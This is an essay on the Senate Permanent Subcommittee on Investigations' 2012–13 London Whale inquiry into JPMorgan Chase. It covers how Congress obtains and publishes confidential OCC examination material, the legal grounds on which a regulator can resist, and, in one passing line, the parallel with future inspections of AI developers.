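# Confidential Bank Supervisory Material in the Senate's London Whale Investigation, and What It Means for AI Inspections

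## Bank examination secrecy and the London Whale losses

In 2012, people in the credit markets gave the nickname "London Whale" to Bruno Iksil, a trader in JPMorgan Chase's London office whose positions had grown large enough to move prices. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion on those positions. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a 300-page report published by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations in March 2013, describes how it happened. Much of the evidence came from the bank's emails and recorded telephone calls, and some came from the ordinarily secret files of its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

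People who design inspections of the companies that build the most capable AI models will face the same problem. When something goes wrong, a legislature will want to know what inspectors had learned in confidence.

### What the OCC does

Federal examiners routinely visit banks to check whether they are managing their risks well, as Perkins (2020) points out in *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators*. Most American industries have no such visits. Banks owe their depositors money on short notice but lend it out for years, so a bank that misjudges its risks can fail quickly. The government insures deposits to protect savers, but this insurance may tempt banks to take bigger risks, since the public will bear part of the loss. The examiners' job is to keep those risks within bounds.

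The OCC, a bureau of the US Treasury, charters national banks and examines them for "safety and soundness", which roughly means whether they are likely to stay solvent and well run. The banks fund it. Zeissler and Metrick (2019) note in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale E*, a Yale teaching case, that a bank can choose a state charter over a national one, so the OCC in effect competes with state regulators for customers. That gives it some reason to keep banks content.

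The OCC kept a permanent team of examiners at each of the 19 largest banks it supervised. Scott Waterhouse, the Examiner-in-Charge, led the team of about 65 at JPMorgan Chase. The team read the routine reports that went to the bank's board, managers and auditors, and carried out about 60 examinations a year, each covering one part of the business and lasting three to six weeks.

The OCC's team of 65 was small for a bank with more than $2 trillion in assets. Ten of them worked on capital markets under examiner Fred Crumlish, and they spent most of their time on the investment bank, which held more assets than the unit where the losses began. The OCC also had examiners in London who understood derivatives, but it assigned none of them to examine that unit's London operations.

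### What examiners write, and who reads it

At the end of each examination, the OCC discusses the results with the bank's managers and then sends them a supervisory letter setting out its findings. The letter may contain recommendations, which the bank is free to ignore. It may also contain Matters Requiring Attention, which are numbered criticisms that the bank must answer promptly and correct. In December 2010, for instance, the OCC used one of these to tell JPMorgan Chase's investment unit to document its investment decisions.

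A new rule will raise the threshold for such criticisms at the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. It takes effect on 2 November 2026, according to *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. The OCC (2026) says the rule puts financial risks ahead of shortcomings in policy, process and documentation. The 2010 criticism was about documentation, so it might be harder to issue under the new rule.

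Once a year the OCC also compiles the year's examinations into a report of examination, gives it to the board of directors and meets with them to discuss it. It gives the bank a CAMELS rating, named for the six things it covers: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Each is scored from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), as is the bank overall. A bank with a poor rating pays more for its deposit insurance.

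The usual readers of examination material are the examiners and their superiors, the bank's senior managers and directors, and other regulators with a stake in the bank. Shareholders, depositors and journalists do not see it. Regulators usually say secrecy lets bankers talk more freely and examiners write more bluntly. They add that raw criticism could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money before the bank can fix the problem, and that the files contain private information about customers and trading positions.

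The OCC can also take formal enforcement action by fining a bank, banning individuals from the industry or issuing a cease and desist order. It publicly announced the order in this case, so outsiders could read it, but they could not read the letters behind it.

### The trades

JPMorgan Chase takes in more in deposits than it lends out. In 2012 its Chief Investment Office (CIO), which had a staff of about 425, invested the surplus of about $350 billion. According to the OCC, that sum alone would have made the CIO the seventh largest bank in the country. The CIO held mostly conservative investments, but in 2006 it approved a plan to trade credit derivatives and later named this activity the Synthetic Credit Portfolio.

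A credit derivative is a contract whose value depends on whether one or more borrowers can keep paying their debts. The most common type, the credit default swap, works much like insurance, with one party paying regular premiums and the other paying out if the borrower defaults. Traders call the insurer's side "long" and the insured side "short". The CIO's largest holdings were in indices, each a basket of swaps on 100 or 125 companies.

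The notional size of a position is the face amount of the debt its contracts refer to, which is usually much more than anyone has paid for the contracts. Net notional size is what remains after long and short positions offset each other.

The portfolio's net notional size grew from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011. In December the bank told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which regulators use to set how much capital a bank must hold. Banks usually do this by selling risky assets. The CIO's traders instead kept their short positions and bought long ones to offset them, and by the end of March 2012 the net notional size had reached $157 billion. The bank called the portfolio a hedge that would pay out if the bank's borrowers got into difficulty. But the purchases had made the portfolio net long, so in a credit crisis it would now lose money alongside the bank's loans.

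The portfolio was already losing money in calm conditions. The CIO reported losses of $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March, but the actual losses were larger. Credit derivatives of this type have no single official price. Dealers quote a range, and the CIO had normally valued its holdings near the middle of it. From late January it began to choose prices within the range that made its losses look smaller. A junior trader, Julien Grout, kept a spreadsheet for five days in March that compared the two methods. By 16 March, it showed a loss for the year of $161 million as reported and $593 million at midpoint prices.

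The bank's controller reviewed the CIO's valuations in May and found them "consistent with industry practices". After its investigators listened to recorded calls in which CIO staff disparaged their own figures, the bank changed its position and in July added $660 million to its first-quarter losses. It still maintained that the valuations had not clearly broken bank policy or accounting rules, and said it was correcting them because the London staff had not acted in good faith. The Subcommittee, however, found that the bank had hidden the losses. The spreadsheet and the calls indicate that at least the traders knew they were understating the losses.

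The CIO's risk controls had triggered repeated warnings, as the unit breached its risk limits and advisories more than 330 times between January and April. In late January it switched to a new model for value-at-risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might lose over a short period, and the measured risk fell by half overnight. In February another model estimated a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year. CIO staff dismissed the figure as "garbage", but it turned out to be very nearly right.

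On 23 March Ina Drew, who ran the CIO, ordered the traders to stop trading. But the market in these indices is small. The company that administers most of them lists only 14 banks that trade them, and a holder this large could not get out quickly. The reported loss reached $2 billion in May, $4.4 billion by the end of June and at least $6.2 billion by the end of the year.

### What the resident examiners saw

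The OCC learned from newspapers that JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank it supervised, was behind the London Whale trades. When it later searched its own files, the earliest explicit reference it could find to the bank's Synthetic Credit Portfolio was in a routine risk report dated 27 January 2012, about five years after the trading began.

Part of the explanation is that the bank kept the portfolio out of the OCC's view. The lists of portfolios that the CIO gave the OCC from 2007 did not name it, and the CIO renamed and merged the larger portfolios around it several times, for what Drew said were business reasons. At a quarterly meeting, also on 27 January 2012, the CIO's finance chief, John Wilmot, told examiners that its trading portfolios would shrink during the year. According to Zeissler and Metrick, Iksil had obtained approval for his new strategy the day before. Wilmot later said he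 had not known what tactics the traders would use. The OCC then stopped receiving monthly reports with the CIO's results, just as the positions were growing rapidly.

The examiners did not ask about the missing reports. They also said nothing about the risk limit breaches, even though the reports recording them arrived on time. A year earlier, in January 2011, the CIO had exceeded one of its limits and stayed over it for seven weeks. The OCC asked why, got no further detail and dropped the matter, which its staff later called "one of our misses".

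In May 2012 the OCC's head of large-bank supervision was still advising Thomas Curry, who had been running the agency for a month, that the losses were an embarrassment for the bank's leaders and not a safety issue. Curry disagreed and ordered reviews of both the bank and the OCC. The review of the OCC produced a confidential internal report in October 2012 that criticised the agency for failing to follow up the breaches. The usual reasons for secrecy, which are mostly about protecting banks and their customers, apply less well to a report on the agency's own failures.

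### From the press reports to the Senate hearing

The Subcommittee belongs to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs and exists to conduct investigations. Carl Levin chaired it in 2013 and John McCain was its senior minority member; staff from both sides wrote the report. Over nine months they collected nearly 90,000 documents, went through more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges, and interviewed bank employees and OCC examiners. The main dates are these:

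- **6 April 2012:** Press reports connect the huge credit trades to JPMorgan Chase. Levin's office begins making preliminary inquiries the same month.
- **9 April 2012:** Curry takes over as Comptroller of the Currency.
- **13 April 2012:** Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, calls the affair "a tempest in a teapot". His finance chief tells investors that regulators can see the positions in full. By the end of the month the OCC considers the matter closed.
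- **10 May 2012:** The bank discloses a $2 billion loss, and the OCC soon begins an intensive inquiry.
- **13 and 19 June 2012:** Dimon testifies before the Senate Banking Committee and then the House Financial Services Committee.
- **July 2012:** The Subcommittee opens its investigation. The bank restates its first-quarter results, and the OCC lowers the management part of its CAMELS rating.
- **August to December 2012:** The OCC sends the bank six supervisory letters about the trades, with 20 Matters Requiring Attention between them.
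- **14 January 2013:** The OCC issues a cease and desist order with the bank's consent. The Federal Reserve (2013), which supervises the parent company, issues its own order about the same failings.
- **15 March 2013:** The Subcommittee holds its hearing, with the report released to accompany it.

The OCC (2013) announced its order on 14 January 2013, and the bank's signed agreement has the same date, although the Subcommittee's report gives the year as 2012 in one place.

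The order was also the OCC's fullest public finding about the trades before the hearing. The findings in OCC's *Consent Order* (2013) take up about three pages. They describe the growth in risk and the losses, then give one sentence to each of five weaknesses, which were in the bank's oversight, risk management, valuation, internal audit and control of its models. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The findings do not name a trader, and they do not mention hidden losses or the reports that the OCC had received and left unread or unanswered.

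## A committee's power to obtain examination material and publish it

The letters and emails behind the consent order stayed in the OCC's confidential files. The Constitution does not mention a right of Congress to see such files, but the Supreme Court has inferred one from the power to legislate, reasoning that legislators need to know how existing laws are working before they can sensibly change them.

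The same reasoning limits the power to inquiries with a legislative purpose. A committee may not use an inquiry to put someone on trial or, in the Court's words, to "expose for the sake of exposure". These limits rarely stop an investigation of a government agency, because courts tend to presume that the purpose is legislative, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). A committee can clearly ask why bank examiners missed the London Whale trades and whether the law should change as a result.

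### From a staff inquiry to a subpoena

Most congressional investigations rely on requests. Staff telephone or write to an agency, ask for a briefing or documents, and usually get at least part of what they want.

The Subcommittee's rules in 2012, printed in the Congressional Record (2011), distinguish a preliminary inquiry from an investigation. The chair can approve a preliminary inquiry alone and need only tell the senior minority member, who can likewise start one with the minority's staff. An investigation needs the agreement of both, so the senior Republican must have agreed to the London Whale investigation by the time it opened.

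The next step up is a letter from the chair that lists the documents the Subcommittee wants and sets a deadline. It carries more weight than a call from staff because it shows that the committee is asking, not just one senator's office. But it is still a request, so the recipient can refuse, hand over part of the material, black out passages, let staff read the documents without keeping copies, or ask for promises about confidentiality. Refusing is not a crime, but lying to a committee's investigators can bring up to five years in prison, even if the speaker was not under oath.

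Agencies have practical reasons to cooperate. Congress writes the laws that give them their powers and usually sets their budgets, and the Senate confirms many of their heads. Congress has less budgetary influence over the OCC, which banks fund. But the threat of legislation was credible in 2012, because two years earlier Congress had voted to abolish another regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision, and give much of its work to the OCC.

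If the letter fails, the chair can issue a subpoena. In most of the Senate this requires the senior minority member's consent or a vote. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Subcommittee and its parent committee are now the only Senate bodies whose chairs don't need that consent. The Subcommittee's chair doesn't need a vote either, but has to notify the senior minority member, give written notice to the two leaders of the parent committee, and then wait 48 hours, not counting weekends. The two leaders can waive the wait, or the chair can skip it by certifying in writing that the subpoena is urgent.

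The Subcommittee readopted this rule about two weeks before the London Whale hearing (Congressional Record, 2013), and its current rules keep it in substance (Congressional Record, 2025). The rule gives the chair unusual freedom. In 2013, the chairs of three other subcommittees under the same parent committee could issue a subpoena only if the senior minority member approved or did not object within one to three days. If that member objected, the subcommittee had to vote. The House has moved towards giving chairs more freedom. The chair of its Financial Services Committee, which also oversees bank regulators, can normally issue a subpoena after giving the senior minority member 48 hours' notice and a full copy, according to the law firm Covington's guide, *Congressional Investigations and the Rules of the 119th Congress* (2025).

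The recipient of a congressional subpoena usually cannot ask a court to cancel it. It has to refuse to comply, then raise its objections if Congress tries to enforce the subpoena. If a committee subpoenas the OCC for papers about a bank, the bank cannot refuse, because the subpoena is addressed to the OCC, and the OCC may have little wish to fight on the bank's behalf. Courts have therefore sometimes let someone in the bank's position sue the holder of the records, as long as they do not sue the members of Congress.

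An agency or company may be willing to hand over documents but want a subpoena to protect it against the complaint that it gave away secrets voluntarily. Congressional staff call this a "friendly subpoena". The Subcommittee's report says that the regulators cooperated fully in 2012 and 2013, but that alone does not show whether the OCC answered a letter or received a friendly subpoena.

### When the recipient refuses

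Wilfully defying a congressional subpoena is a misdemeanour under 2 U.S.C. 192, punishable by a fine and up to a year in jail. The committee reports the refusal to the full chamber, whose presiding officer certifies it to the US attorney in Washington. The statute directs the US attorney to put the case to a grand jury.

Senators disagree about whether the full Senate must vote before a witness is referred for prosecution for contempt. The question came up when the Subcommittee's parent committee voted to hold Anthony Fauci, a former health official, in contempt. In Rev's transcript, *Fauci Contempt Vote*, the senior Democrat, Gary Peters, insists that only the full Senate can refer a witness for prosecution, and complains that the chairman, Rand Paul, has suggested he might do so without a Senate vote. The statute does not expressly require one, but the Congressional Research Service thinks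 past practice and court decisions suggest that it is needed, which supports Peters's position.

Peters also argued, correctly, that criminal contempt is a punishment and does not make anyone answer a question. It does not make anyone hand over documents either, so a Comptroller of the Currency could be convicted while the supervisory letters stayed in the OCC's files.

Conviction is unlikely in any case, because the US attorney belongs to the Justice Department, which answers to the President. Past practice suggests that the department will not prosecute an official who withholds documents at the President's direction. In other cases, it claims the right to decide whether an official has broken the law. An agency head who refused a subpoena with the White House's support would therefore run little legal risk. The risk would be greater without that support, although the department could still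 decline to prosecute.

The Senate's other main option is a civil suit under 28 U.S.C. 1365, in which it asks the federal district court in Washington to order compliance. This is a better way to get documents, because a person who disobeys the order is in contempt of court and the judge can continue sanctions until the documents are produced. But the statute does not cover an executive official who is acting in an official capacity and asserts a "governmental privilege". The OCC would probably argue that this term includes the bank examination privilege, the qualified protection courts give to examiners' opinions. One district court has suggested that the Senate could rely on other jurisdictional laws instead, but that suggestion is weak support for a suit.

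The House has no equivalent statute and sues on its own authority, with mixed results. Its case against Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, went through several rounds of appeal and ended in a settlement, and he gave a closed-door interview more than two years after the subpoena. Covington notes that in May 2025 the House Judiciary Committee dropped a suit to make two Justice Department officials testify. Such delays matter because a House subpoena lapses with the Congress that issued it, so an administration can often wait for it to expire.

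Each chamber also has an older power to order its own sergeant at arms to arrest a defiant witness and hold them until they comply. Neither has used it since the 1930s.

A private company has none of an official's protections. The Justice Department has no institutional reason to spare a bank from prosecution, and the exception for governmental privilege in the Senate's civil enforcement statute doesn't apply to the bank. Congress therefore has much stronger legal powers against a bank than against the bank's regulator. In practice, Congress gets regulators' documents by bargaining, and the prospect of an uncomfortable public hearing probably influences regulators more than the prospect of jail.

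### The secrecy laws and their exceptions for Congress

A regulator that wants to withhold material from a committee may cite the laws that make its files confidential. Most of these laws allow disclosure to Congress, though in different ways.

One such law, *18 USC 1906*, applies to bank examiners and to some employees of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They commit a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, if they disclose the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for its loans to outsiders without written permission from the regulator or the bank's board. The offence does not cover disclosures ordered by a court or directed by Congress, either chamber or a "duly authorized" committee.

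This law covers naming borrowers or describing collateral, which is much narrower than its heading, "information from a bank examination report", suggests. Criticising a bank's value-at-risk model does neither, so the law would have covered little of what the OCC wrote about the London Whale trades, even without the exception for Congress. It would matter more in an ordinary examination of a bank's loans, where an examiner might reasonably doubt that a chair's written request amounts to a "direction". That doubt would be a good reason to ask for a friendly subpoena.

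The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records but exempts some kinds, including bank examination reports. A separate clause, 5 U.S.C. 552(d), provides that the act is not authority to withhold information from Congress. The OCC can therefore cite the exemption to refuse a newspaper's request, but not a committee's. The clause does not require the agency to hand anything over, however, and it does not affect any separate privilege.

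A third provision, the U.S. Code's *31 U.S.C. § 714 Audit of Financial Institutions Examination Council* (2023), requires GAO to audit the OCC and the other federal bank regulators. The regulators must give GAO access to their records, including samples of examination reports and the working papers behind them. GAO's staff may not publicly identify a bank that is still open, or its customers. These secrecy rules do not authorise a regulator's staff to withhold information from a committee "of jurisdiction" or any of its members, and they do not stop GAO from telling such a committee what it found.

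Those who want to withhold material from a committee also often cite the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal confidential business information unless the law authorises them to. The Congressional Research Service found nothing in the act's legislative history to suggest that Congress meant it to keep information from Congress. Federal courts have also held that neither agencies nor private parties can withhold documents from Congress by citing a law against public disclosure, because giving a document to a committee is not the same as publishing it.

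### Ashland Oil, Exxon and the company's right to know

Two disputes over energy companies' secrets established much of that case law. Both reached the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In both, the company sued the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had its data, rather than the committee that wanted it.

Ashland Oil had given the FTC confidential figures on its natural gas reserves, and a House subcommittee asked the FTC for them. Ashland objected, citing a law that barred the FTC from making trade secrets public. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), the court refused to block the transfer because Ashland had not shown that the subcommittee would necessarily publish the figures. Ashland's fear was reasonable, since congressional committees do publish material, but the law restricted the FTC, which was not proposing to publish anything.

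Two years later, Exxon made a more modest request. A Senate subcommittee investigating oil companies' holdings of coal and uranium wanted material that Exxon had given the FTC. According to *When Congress Seeks Cos.' Nonpublic Info From Regulators* (Baugh, Cooke and Heller, 2022), Exxon asked the court to hold the documents back until it had an assurance that nothing would be made public without a majority vote of the committee or subcommittee. The judges seem to have had some sympathy with the company's worry about leaks, but they refused to impose the condition, saying that courts must assume committees "will act responsibly with confidential data". They would consider intervening only if Exxon could point to an immediate threat of illegal disclosure.

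That standard is hard to meet. A company can rarely prove that a committee is about to leak material it hasn't yet received, and once the material has leaked, it is too late to protect it.

Both companies at least found out in time to sue. A company's right to be told depends on the agency. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau must notify a financial institution in writing, and send it a copy of the request, before giving Congress information the institution has marked as a trade secret or confidential. The Consumer Product Safety Commission must notify an affected company immediately. These rules generally do not let the company stop the disclosure, as Baugh and colleagues point out, but they give it time to negotiate redactions and prepare for an investigation it may not have known about.

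The documents in the two cases were the companies' own data. A bank supervisory letter also contains the examiners' judgments, which the regulator may have its own reasons to keep private. Neither company's lawsuit required the court to decide what happens when the agency itself objects.

### Committees and individual members

A senator who writes to the OCC without acting for a committee is treated like a member of the public for most legal purposes. Under the Food and Drug Administration's rules, that agency gives confidential material to a committee or subcommittee chair who asks for it on committee business, but treats an ordinary member's letter like a request from the public. In a 2017 opinion, the Justice Department similarly read the Freedom of Information Act's clause about Congress as applying only to requests from the chair of a committee with oversight of the agency.

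There are some exceptions. The GAO statute mentions individual members of committees of jurisdiction, but it only removes one ground for refusing their requests and does not give them a right to the documents. A minority can make more use of 5 U.S.C. 2954. Under that statute, any five members of the Subcommittee's parent committee, or any seven members of the House oversight committee, can request information from an executive agency on matters within their committee's jurisdiction without the chair's approval.

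House Democrats used this law to seek the Trump Organization's financial papers from the General Services Administration, which held them because it had leased the company a building for a hotel. They got the papers, but it took years, and it is unclear whether members can enforce such a request. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2020 that they could sue, but the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after the members dropped their case.

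This is rarely a problem for the Subcommittee. It is a "duly authorized" body whose remit covers most of the government, and Baugh and colleagues expect it to claim access to the files of nearly any executive agency. Someone could still argue that the Senate Banking Committee is the committee of jurisdiction for the OCC, but they would have to overcome the Subcommittee's long history of investigating banks.

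### Regulator, bank or auditor

A committee can choose whom to ask for a supervisory letter, because several parties may have it. The OCC wrote it, the bank received it, and an auditor may have copied it.

The regulator has the most complete file, including the final letter, the drafts, the examiners' emails, the bank's replies and any record of disagreement among officials. A committee has no real substitute for this file if it wants to know whether the regulator did its job. JPMorgan Chase, for example, could not have supplied the OCC's internal report on the OCC's own failures. A committee can also use the file to check the bank's account of events. To test the finance chief's claim that regulators could see the positions in full, it had to look at what the regulators had. But if the agency refuses to hand the file over, the committee has little legal power to compel it.

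The bank is easier to compel than the regulator, and it has the traders' emails, recorded calls and internal spreadsheets, which the regulator lacks. It also has the supervisory letters it received, but the OCC's disclosure rules forbid a bank to pass those on without the agency's permission. A bank that is subpoenaed for the letters will ask the OCC what to do, so the committee ends up negotiating with the regulator anyway. Court decisions on laws against public disclosure give the committee the stronger legal argument, but few banks would want to defy the agency that examines them.

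A bank may also be happy to hand over some supervisory material, particularly anything that makes the regulator look slow or confused, so the committee has reason not to rely on the bank's selection.

GAO has a statutory right to see the regulators' records and, as part of the legislative branch, has no reason to withhold them from a committee. It is well placed to answer questions about many banks, such as whether examiners follow up on breaches of risk limits, but poorly placed to investigate one bank by name. GAO cannot publicly identify an open bank, so a public GAO report on the London Whale trades could not have named JPMorgan Chase. It also needs the regulator's written consent to carry out an examination on a bank's premises.

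The Treasury's inspector general, who reports to both Congress and the department, can also audit the OCC. The law requires such a review when a bank's failure costs the deposit insurance fund a large sum. JPMorgan Chase stayed comfortably solvent, so the law did not require one.

The Subcommittee drew on both the bank's records and the OCC's. This seems clearly right for an inquiry into a particular loss, because each party had an interest in blaming the other and held documents the other would not have volunteered.

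### Publication

The chair can demand documents without other members' approval, but cannot publish a report that way. Under the rules in force in 2012, a majority of the Subcommittee had to approve any report before its release. Every member also had to be given ten days to comment, unless most of the minority members waived this in writing. A public hearing needed the approval of either a majority or both the chair and the senior minority member. The minority members could block a hearing by objecting unanimously, unless the full committee overruled them.

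None of the Subcommittee's 19 rules deals specifically with papers that an agency has given to staff in confidence. Testimony from a closed session stays secret unless a majority votes to release it, and reporting a possible crime to the authorities does not authorise the Subcommittee to release the evidence. The Senate's standing rules forbid senators and staff to reveal confidential committee business, on pain of expulsion or dismissal. Beyond that, a supervisory letter has only the protection the agency can negotiate. In its London Whale report, the Subcommittee quoted the OCC's supervisory letters but kept their full text under seal, citing them as exhibits without releasing them.

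An outsider has almost no way to enforce such a bargain in court, because under the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" for what they say in either house. Courts apply the clause to legislative work generally, including committee hearings, reports and votes, and it bars both lawsuits and prosecutions. If a senator reads a confidential letter aloud at a hearing, neither the bank nor the regulator can sue over it.

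The Supreme Court set limits on this protection in *Gravel v. United States* (1972). Senator Mike Gravel had called a meeting of his subcommittee on public buildings, read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and put the rest into the record. He then arranged for Beacon Press, a private publisher, to publish them as a book. A grand jury wanted to question one of his aides. The Court held that the Speech or Debate Clause protected the meeting and covered an aide's help as fully as the senator's own acts. The clause did not protect the arrangement with Beacon Press, because the Senate did not need a commercial edition to do its work.

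In *Doe v. McMillan* (1973), parents sued after a House committee published a report on schools in Washington, D.C. that included test papers, absence lists and disciplinary records with their children's names on them. The Supreme Court held that the committee's members and staff were immune for compiling the report and voting to publish it, however careless they had been about the names. But it let the case continue against the officials who printed and distributed the report, because they had no absolute immunity for sending copies to the public beyond what the legislature reasonably needed.

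Some of these distinctions are harder to apply now that committees post their reports online, where anyone can read them. In 1973 reports were distributed on paper, and a court could at least ask how many copies had gone outside Congress. Courts have not settled how far *Doe* limits online publication. A bank relying on the case would also have to persuade a court that the public did not need to know how the bank's regulator had performed, which is harder than arguing that the public did not need to see a child's test paper.

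Publicity about a report gets less protection than the report itself. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a scientist to sue a senator over a newsletter and a press release that mocked his research, although the same words in a Senate speech would have been immune. A senator's office that wants to quote a supervisory letter is therefore safest quoting it in the official report. The Speech or Debate Clause probably does not protect an office that passes the letter privately to a journalist. Even then, the criminal laws on secrecy hardly apply, because 18 U.S.C. 1906 covers examiners and GAO staff, and Congress apparently never meant the Trade Secrets Act to cover its own employees. The most likely penalty is discipline by the Senate.

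The person who supplies a document to a senator has less legal protection than the senator. In *Gravel* the Court also held that a grand jury could ask the aide where the Pentagon Papers had come from, as long as the questions did not touch on legislative acts. An examiner who gave a senator a supervisory letter without permission could not count on the senator's immunity and would have to rely on whistleblower laws instead.

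## Grounds on which a regulator can resist

Most secrecy laws have exceptions for Congress, so an agency that wants to keep examination files from a committee needs other grounds. It can invoke a privilege that judges created for lawsuits, or cite its own regulations. It can also argue that disclosure would make bankers and examiners less frank, start a run on the bank or spoil an enforcement case. The Subcommittee said that the regulators cooperated fully, but the OCC could still have raised any of these points in private in 2012.

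### The bank examination privilege

A privilege is a right to withhold relevant evidence from a court. The bank examination privilege protects examiners' opinions about a bank. It belongs to the regulator, so a bank cannot give it up.

Judge Douglas Ginsburg set out the usual test for the D.C. Circuit in *In Re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992). The case followed a slump in New England property. Shareholders of Fleet/Norstar, which owned several banks, claimed that its officers had misled them between September 1989 and April 1990 about its bad loans. They wanted the examination reports to show what the officers knew at the time. Fleet said it could not release the reports without the regulators' permission, and the OCC and the Federal Reserve Board also refused to release them.

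A district judge ordered the agencies to hand over everything they had already sent to Fleet and the factual parts of their examiners' interview notes. The judge suggested that the agencies could stop sending the reports to banks if they wanted secrecy. The appeals court upheld the order for the interview notes but rejected the reasoning about the reports. Examiners send a bank its report so that the bank can correct the problems, and a privilege that ended when the bank received the report would protect very little.

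Under Ginsburg's test, the privilege covers only opinions and recommendations, so a court has to separate these from purely factual material, which the agency must produce. In a letter about the London Whale trades, the number of times the CIO breached its risk limits would be a fact, and the examiners' view of why its managers tolerated the breaches would be an opinion. Some material is harder to classify, such as a CAMELS rating, which is a number that expresses a judgement.

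The court then decides whether the need for the opinions outweighs the harm of disclosing them. It must consider at least these factors:

- how relevant the material is
- whether other evidence is available
- how serious the case and its issues are
- what part the government plays in the case
- whether disclosure would make government employees more timid in future

Ginsburg accepted that the need for the material can prevail when disclosing it would provide information about alleged government misconduct or serve the public's interest in effective government. A judge who orders disclosure can limit the harm by blacking out passages or restricting who may see them.

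The privilege also does not cover everything in a regulator's file. In *Lundy v. Interfirst Corp* (1985), in the federal district court in Washington, the Comptroller did not claim the privilege for documents that the bank had submitted during its regular examination. On that approach, the risk reports that JPMorgan Chase sent the OCC in early 2012 would not be privileged.

### Why a rule for courts does not bind a committee

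Courts developed the privilege to settle disputes between litigants. The test relies on a judge to read the documents in private and weigh one side's need against the other's interest in secrecy. A committee has no such judge, and Ginsburg's opinion does not discuss Congress. Congress has long maintained that its committees can decide for themselves whether to honour privileges that judges created, even attorney-client privilege.

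In reply, agencies such as the OCC could reasonably cite *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a dispute over subpoenas for the President's financial records. The Supreme Court remarked there that people who receive congressional subpoenas keep their common-law and constitutional privileges. Its examples were communications with a lawyer and those covered by executive privilege, the President's claim to keep the executive branch's communications confidential. The remark did not decide the case, and it did not mention bank examinations.

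The OCC could also argue that its internal deliberations have some constitutional protection. In *Committee on Oversight and Government Reform v. Lynch* (2016), a district judge in Washington accepted that the Justice Department could assert a privilege for internal deliberations against a House committee, but ordered the department to hand over the papers, largely because it had already made their substance public. The privilege argument suits examiners' drafts and emails better than supervisory letters, which the OCC has already sent outside the government.

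If a court had applied Ginsburg's test to the London Whale inquiry, the Subcommittee would have had a strong case. It was investigating whether a regulator had done its job, which is close to the test's examples of when need should prevail. Also, only the OCC had its internal emails.

But the OCC might not need to win the argument, because merely asserting the privilege could bring the agency within the exception in the Senate's civil enforcement statute. The privilege therefore probably matters more in negotiations than one would expect from its legal merits.

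### The OCC's current disclosure rules

The OCC's regulations call examination reports, supervisory correspondence, enforcement files and other records that the agency may withhold from the public "non-public OCC information." The OCC describes this information as "confidential and privileged" and says it will not normally disclose it to third parties. The information remains the OCC's property, and a recipient may not pass it on without written permission.

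An OCC employee who receives a subpoena must tell the agency immediately. The OCC may then try to have the subpoena withdrawn. If that fails, the employee must appear and "respectfully decline" to produce the information, citing *Touhy v. Ragen* (1951). In *Touhy*, the Supreme Court held that a court could not punish an FBI official for obeying the Attorney General's order to withhold files.

The OCC applies these rules even when a judge asks for the documents. In 1997 it told a court that it had directed a bank's lawyers not to produce 12 years of examination reports, even for the judge to inspect in private. It offered another way to resolve the matter.

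Such rules are useful because they let one office decide what leaves the agency. That office can remove customers' names and treat similar requests alike. Without the rules, an examiner could hand over a file as a favour to a litigant or a politician.

The provisions that set the scope of the OCC's rules and forbid disclosure do not mention Congress. The rules do not apply to proceedings in which the OCC is a party or to records that the Freedom of Information Act requires it to disclose. An OCC lawyer could therefore argue that a congressional committee is a third party like any other.

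I find this argument weak. Courts have already held that statutes against public disclosure do not justify withholding documents from Congress, and a regulation, which an agency makes under powers that Congress gave it, can hardly do more. Even in an ordinary lawsuit, a judge deciding whether documents are privileged may not rely exclusively on the Federal Reserve Board's confidentiality regulations, as the D.C. Circuit held in 1993. *Touhy* would not help the OCC much either, because a committee can subpoena the Comptroller, who has no superior in the OCC to obey.

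The rules also leave disclosure to the Comptroller's "sole discretion". The Comptroller can therefore give a committee a supervisory letter without waiting for a subpoena, and a refusal that cites the rules is also the Comptroller's choice.

### Senator Toomey's request and Senator Hagerty's letter

A regulator can cite confidentiality to resist a request from a member of Congress, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City did in 2022. Pat Toomey, the senior Republican on the Senate Banking Committee, had asked about the bank's decision to revoke an institution's master account, a Federal Reserve account that gives its holder direct access to the central bank's payment systems. The bank's president, Esther George, declined to provide the information because, she said, it was confidential supervisory information.

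This account comes from a June 2026 letter in which Senator Bill Hagerty, a Republican from Tennessee, asked four financial regulators to loosen their secrecy rules (Office of Senator Hagerty, 2026). According to Toomey's staff, George had earlier acknowledged that the information was not confidential supervisory information. If so, the refusal looks bad, since the information had not changed. But this is their side of a private exchange, and George may have corrected a mistake after taking legal advice.

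Another point in George's defence is that Toomey was in the minority and could not issue a subpoena for the committee. Refusing him is therefore weaker evidence of defiance than refusing the committee would have been. But the refusal shows how little a minority member can do about a claim of confidentiality, even one that may be wrong.

Hagerty accepts that an appropriate level of confidentiality helps regulators and banks speak candidly, but he objects that officials can apply the label whenever disclosure would be "inconvenient". He also cites letters in which the FDIC told banks to pause or refrain from providing services involving digital assets. Banks could not publish these letters or easily seek help from Congress, because the FDIC had labelled them confidential supervisory information. Hagerty sees this as policymaking without statutory authority.

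The FDIC could answer that examiners routinely ask banks to hold off on a risky new business while the examiners study it, and that requests to particular banks must be made in private. That seems fair for one bank but less convincing when an agency sends similar instructions to many, because the letters then work like a general policy, which outsiders can debate without learning much about any one bank's condition. The FDIC published correspondence on the subject in February 2025.

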